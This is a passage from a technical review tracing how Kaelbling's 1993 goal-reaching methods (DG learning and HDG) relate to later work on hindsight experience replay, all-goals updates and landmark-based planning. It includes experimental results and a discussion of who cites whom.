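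A second method ran ordinary DG learning alongside HDG and used the distances DG learned to draw the regions. This loses HDG's savings, because the agent must also keep the full DG table. On a grid with slightly different walls, the second method scored 0.0247 against 0.0647 for the first, even though its regions were close to optimal. Ashar found this surprising and suspected that the learning rate had already fallen too far by the time the regions were good.

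Finally, Ashar added the second level of landmarks that Kaelbling had proposed for very large worlds. For these tests she raised the chance of landing on the intended square to 0.5. On the 10-by-10 grid, DG learning scored 0.0787, HDG with one level of landmarks 0.0482, and HDG with two levels 0.0422. Ashar calls the difference between one level and two insignificant, but judging by the standard deviations she gives, it was significant.

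A single run of 500,000 steps on a 30-by-30 grid came out in the same order:

| Agent | Goals per step | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal agent | 0.0339 | not given |
| DG learning | 0.0234 | just over 4 hours |
| HDG, one level | 0.0152 | 80 minutes |
| HDG, two levels | 0.0109 | 60 minutes |

This reverses the earlier result for a grid of that size, where HDG had scored two and a half times as high as DG learning. A longer run gives DG learning more time to benefit from its better paths, which could explain its higher average but not why HDG no longer led even at the start. Ashar had also changed the learning rates and the reliability of the moves, but did not test these changes separately. She wanted more experiments with several levels in larger worlds before drawing conclusions about the hierarchical algorithms.

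## What later research took from the papers, and what it cites

Researchers later moved to the larger worlds that Ashar wanted, mostly using neural networks instead of tables. They have built agents that reach changing goals in mazes, video games and robot simulations, often with methods very similar to DG learning or HDG. Some cite Kaelbling's 1993 papers and others don't. Similarity alone doesn't show that they knew her work, because people working on the same problem can arrive at the same solution independently.

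### Kaelbling's own follow-ups

Kaelbling returned to the subject in 1999, when she, Andrew Moore and Leemon Baird published a method that uses what they called an airport data structure. Lane and Kaelbling write in *Toward Hierachical Decomposition for Planning in Uncertain Environments* that the structure encodes how to get from any state to any other, though not always by the best route.

Lane and Kaelbling's 2001 method explicitly follows HDG. They again discuss a delivery robot, but now it has several packages to deliver, some more important than others. The packages change from day to day, while the possible addresses stay the same. HDG cannot weigh one goal against another because it gives every goal the same value.

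Their solution uses the fact that the best route to a single goal is the same for any positive reward. The planner therefore works out one policy and one set of values for each address in advance. When the day's packages arrive, it multiplies each set of values by the reward for that address, and in each state the robot follows the policy with the highest resulting value. To plan across regions, the planner treats each doorway as a goal whose reward is the value of what lies beyond it.

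Lane and Kaelbling credit HDG and the airport method with the idea of treating a random world as a graph with fixed distances, which a shortest-path algorithm can solve. They argue that random slips average out over long distances, provided actions behave similarly everywhere. Their argument partly justifies the approximation Dietterich had found in HDG, but it is less convincing for short trips, such as the five-step legs on Kaelbling's 10-by-10 grid.

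Because the new method compares goals one at a time, it can send the robot to one large reward when several smaller ones close together would be worth more. Lane and Kaelbling accept this to keep the number of stored policies manageable, since more exact methods, including one from a 1998 paper Kaelbling co-wrote, could need exponentially many policies for a single region. They tested their method only on mazes of up to 900 states, divided into at most two regions, and called the results preliminary.

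### Hindsight experience replay

In 2015 Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators, neural networks that take a state and a goal as input and estimate the value of each action. Such a network serves the same purpose as Kaelbling's DG table, but it has far fewer parameters than the table has entries, and it can estimate values for pairs of state and goal it was never trained on. Functions of this kind are generally called goal-conditioned value functions.

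Training the network is difficult if the agent almost never reaches its goal, because every attempt then looks like the same failure. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from these failures. They compare it to a hockey player who shoots wide to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further right, so the player has still learned how to hit that spot.

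The agent makes an attempt, called an episode, and stores every step in a memory known as a replay buffer. Each step is stored once with the original goal and again with one or more substitute goals, such as the state the agent reached at the end. For each copy, the agent calculates the reward it would have received under that goal. The network then trains on random samples from the buffer, using an off-policy method such as a neural-network version of Q-learning.

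This works for the same reason as all-goals updating, because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them. The values are also similar. Andrychowicz and colleagues give a reward of −1 for each step until the agent reaches the goal, so without a discount the value would be minus the DG distance. Their discount factor of 0.98 compresses long distances, so a goal 10 steps away has a value of about −9.1, one 100 steps away has a value of about −43, and no value can fall below −50.

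The main difference is that hindsight replay updates only a few substitute goals and relies on the network to generalise to the rest. A goal also doesn't have to be a complete state. In the robot experiments, the goal was to have an object at a given position, within a certain tolerance, regardless of where the arm ended up.

In one test of hindsight replay, an agent had to turn a random string of bits into a random target string by flipping one bit per action. The network easily solved the puzzle for strings of up to 50 bits with hindsight replay, but only up to 13 bits without it.

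A DG table for 50 bits would need more than 10^31 entries. The network had one hidden layer of 256 units. If the state and goal are its only inputs, it has about 39,000 adjustable numbers, roughly the size of Kaelbling's table for 100 states. However, the puzzle is unusually well suited to generalisation, because the right move is always to flip a bit that differs from the target.

The method also worked on less regular problems. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The same learning algorithm solved none of these tasks without hindsight replay and nearly mastered all three with it. The policy for picking up the box succeeded in two of five trials on a real arm, and in all five after retraining with small errors added to the observations.

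### Which goals to update

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the substitute goals. Picking 4 or 8 states that the agent reached later in the same episode worked best, and was the only strategy with which the agent nearly mastered the sliding task. With more than 8, performance fell because too little of the buffer still had the original goals.

The least successful strategy chose random states from the whole of training. Of the four, it is the closest to Kaelbling's suggestion of saving computation by updating a random selection of goals at each step. So a shortcut that looks harmless in a table may work poorly in a network, where goals share weights and a bad estimate for one can affect the others.

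Sharing a network's weights across goals can also speed up learning for the goal the agent is currently pursuing. In the robot tasks, hindsight replay greatly improved learning even when every episode had the same goal, and learning was faster still when the goals varied. Kaelbling had said that all-goals updating would not speed up learning for the current goal, which is true of a table with separate entries for each goal but not of a network.

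Andrychowicz and colleagues do not cite Kaelbling. They say their work builds most heavily on work by Schaul and colleagues. They cite papers from 2002 and 2011 for off-policy learning of value functions for several tasks, and they credit experience replay to a 1992 paper by Long-Ji Lin, whose thesis Kaelbling had discussed in connection with HDG.

In *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Vivek Veeriah, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh credit Kaelbling with all-goals updating and extend it to neural networks. In *Scaling All-Goals Updates in Reinforcement Learning Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Pardo, Levdik and Kormushev describe two ways to choose which goals to use when replaying a step. They cite Kaelbling for updating all goals with a table, and Andrychowicz and colleagues for hindsight replay, which uses states from later in the episode as goals.

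An ordinary goal-conditioned network has to run once for each goal, so updating every goal takes a lot of computation. Pardo and colleagues designed a network that takes only an image of the world as input. It outputs one map for each action, and each point on the map gives the value of that action for reaching that location. A location k steps away has a value of 0.9^(k−1), so the values can be converted to distances.

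After each step, the agent runs the network on the new image and takes the highest value at each location across all actions. It multiplies these values by 0.9, sets the value at the location it just reached to 1, and trains the map for the action it took, using the result as the target. This performs the DG update for every goal at once, with discounted values instead of step counts.

Pardo and colleagues trained the network on about a million steps from 2,317 random mazes and tested it on 10 new ones. It picked the correct first move for 99% of the pairs of start and goal. A DG table would have to be learned from scratch for each new maze.

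Some of this success came from the network's design, since a version that also updated all goals but compressed the image along the way did much worse. A second experiment gives better evidence about the effect of updating all goals. Pardo and colleagues trained the same kind of ordinary goal-conditioned network on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, using either random goals or every goal, with the same number of examples in each training batch. Random goals gave faster progress at first, but performance then deteriorated, while training on all goals was more stable. The map-producing network outperformed both.

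They also used the maps for exploration. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent choosing random actions reached a key once in 5 million steps, while an agent that repeatedly chose a random reachable goal and went there reached the key 398 times.

### Landmarks chosen from experience

Kaelbling used landmarks to save memory and computation. With neural networks, landmarks became necessary again, this time for accuracy. A network can estimate the distance between any two states with little memory or computation, but its estimates are often wrong for distant goals. Huang, Liu and Su (2019), in *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching*, therefore use the network only for short distances and add these up along a path of landmarks to estimate longer distances.

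Their agent trains the network with hindsight replay and picks landmarks from the states it has visited, choosing ones that are far apart. It links two landmarks if the estimated distance between them is below a threshold, then runs a shortest-path algorithm. From its current state s, it heads for the landmark l with the smallest value of

d(s, l) + d(l, g)

where the first term comes from the network and the second from the map. The goal g is itself on the map, so when it is close the agent can head straight for it, even where an HDG agent would take a detour because the goal lies in another region. Like Dietterich's reconstruction of HDG, the formula measures the first leg from the agent's own state.

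Kim, Seo and Shin (2021), in *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar map to train a second network that proposes subgoals, or intermediate goals. During training, the agent finds the first landmark on the shortest path to the goal, and the network learns to propose a point in that direction but within reach. After training, the agent no longer needs the map.

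| | HDG | Huang and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of short distances | Table | Neural network | Neural network |
| Choice of landmarks | Designer places them | Visited states that are far apart | Visited states that are far apart or unfamiliar |
| Use of the map | Chooses a landmark before every step | Chooses a landmark from the current state | Trains a network to propose subgoals |

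The landmarks helped most on long trips. When Huang and colleagues limited tasks to 50 steps, their method did only slightly better than hindsight replay alone. When a simulated four-legged robot had up to 500 steps to cross a maze, hindsight replay alone hardly learned a reliable policy, while the version with landmarks did much better. In a larger maze, where the robot received a useful reward only at the goal, the landmark method succeeded in half of its attempts after 2 million steps, while HIRO, a leading hierarchical method of the time, never succeeded. When rewards also reflected progress toward the goal, the gap was small, at 90% against 80%.

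Landmarks also helped more in larger worlds in Ashar's first comparison of HDG with DG learning, but for a different reason. Her DG learner only needed more time, whereas Huang and colleagues used landmarks to correct a network whose long-distance estimates stayed unreliable.

Kim and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that also keeps subgoals close to the agent but doesn't favour any direction. In a maze with rewards only at the goal, their method succeeded 65.1% of the time after a million steps, compared with 17.6% for the earlier one. The planning increased the training time from 6 hours to 13.

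Their agent sets a new subgoal only at fixed intervals, so it gives up some of the constant re-planning that Kaelbling thought necessary in a random world. It still beat the earlier method when they added random noise to the robot's position, but the noise was small and very different from the noise in Kaelbling's grid.

### Who first used landmarks

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues cite Kaelbling. Huang and colleagues call the work of Schaul and of Andrychowicz pioneering. Kim and colleagues trace hierarchical learning with goals back to Dayan and Hinton's feudal learning.

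*Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (Lo, Roice and colleagues, 2024) goes further and calls Huang and colleagues the first to use landmark states in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. *A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Roice, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) repeats the claim in the same words. Both papers come from the same group, so they count as one judgement.

The claim is wrong as it stands. Lo and colleagues define the field as learning a policy that takes the goal as an input, and they describe how Huang's agent searches a learned graph of landmarks to choose which one to head for. HDG did both in 1993. Huang and colleagues may well have been the first to combine landmarks with universal value function approximators, and their agent finds its own landmarks, which Kaelbling's did not. An HDG table cannot generalise to unfamiliar states, but an HDG agent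 can head for a goal it has never had before, because it updates its estimates for many goals at every step.

Lo and colleagues cite feudal learning and three later papers that Kaelbling co-wrote, but neither of her 1993 papers. The omission therefore seems more likely an oversight than a judgement that HDG doesn't count.

Their own method does address HDG's main weakness, the detours. They calculate a value v for each state by planning over a small set of landmarks, but the agent does not simply follow those values. Instead, it adds

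γ v(s′) − v(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. This rewards movement in a promising direction without changing which policy is best, so the agent can learn faster and still find routes that bypass the landmarks. When Lo and colleagues had the agent learn directly from the landmark values, it learned much more slowly or settled on a worse policy.

The comparison with HDG is limited because the researchers tested the method on tasks with a single final goal and mostly gave the agent the landmarks and local models in advance. With a deep neural network, the method also settled on a poor policy until they reduced the added reward.

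### The most recent work

Hindsight replay is still a common starting point. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, argue that it wastes experience because the agent learns only which actions led to the goals it later reached. They add two terms to the training objective. One encourages the agent to repeat actions that led to a substitute goal. The other makes its choices more like those it would make for other goals it reached in the same episode.

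On a range of navigation and robot-arm tasks, they report better results than earlier methods that combine hindsight replay with imitation. Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that the second term draws on at least as wide a range of actions as the first, but a wider range need not contain better actions, since an action that leads to one goal may take the agent away from another.

Like Kaelbling, Lei and colleagues aim to learn more from each step. She did this by updating the distance to every goal, while they add guidance for the policy. Their review of earlier work starts with hindsight replay and does not mention her.

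Park and colleagues cite *Learning to Achieve Goals* in 2026 for both the goal-reaching problem and the triangle inequality. Pardo and colleagues also credit the paper. HDG received its clearest recognition around 2000, from Dietterich, from Sutton and colleagues, and from Kaelbling's own work with Lane.
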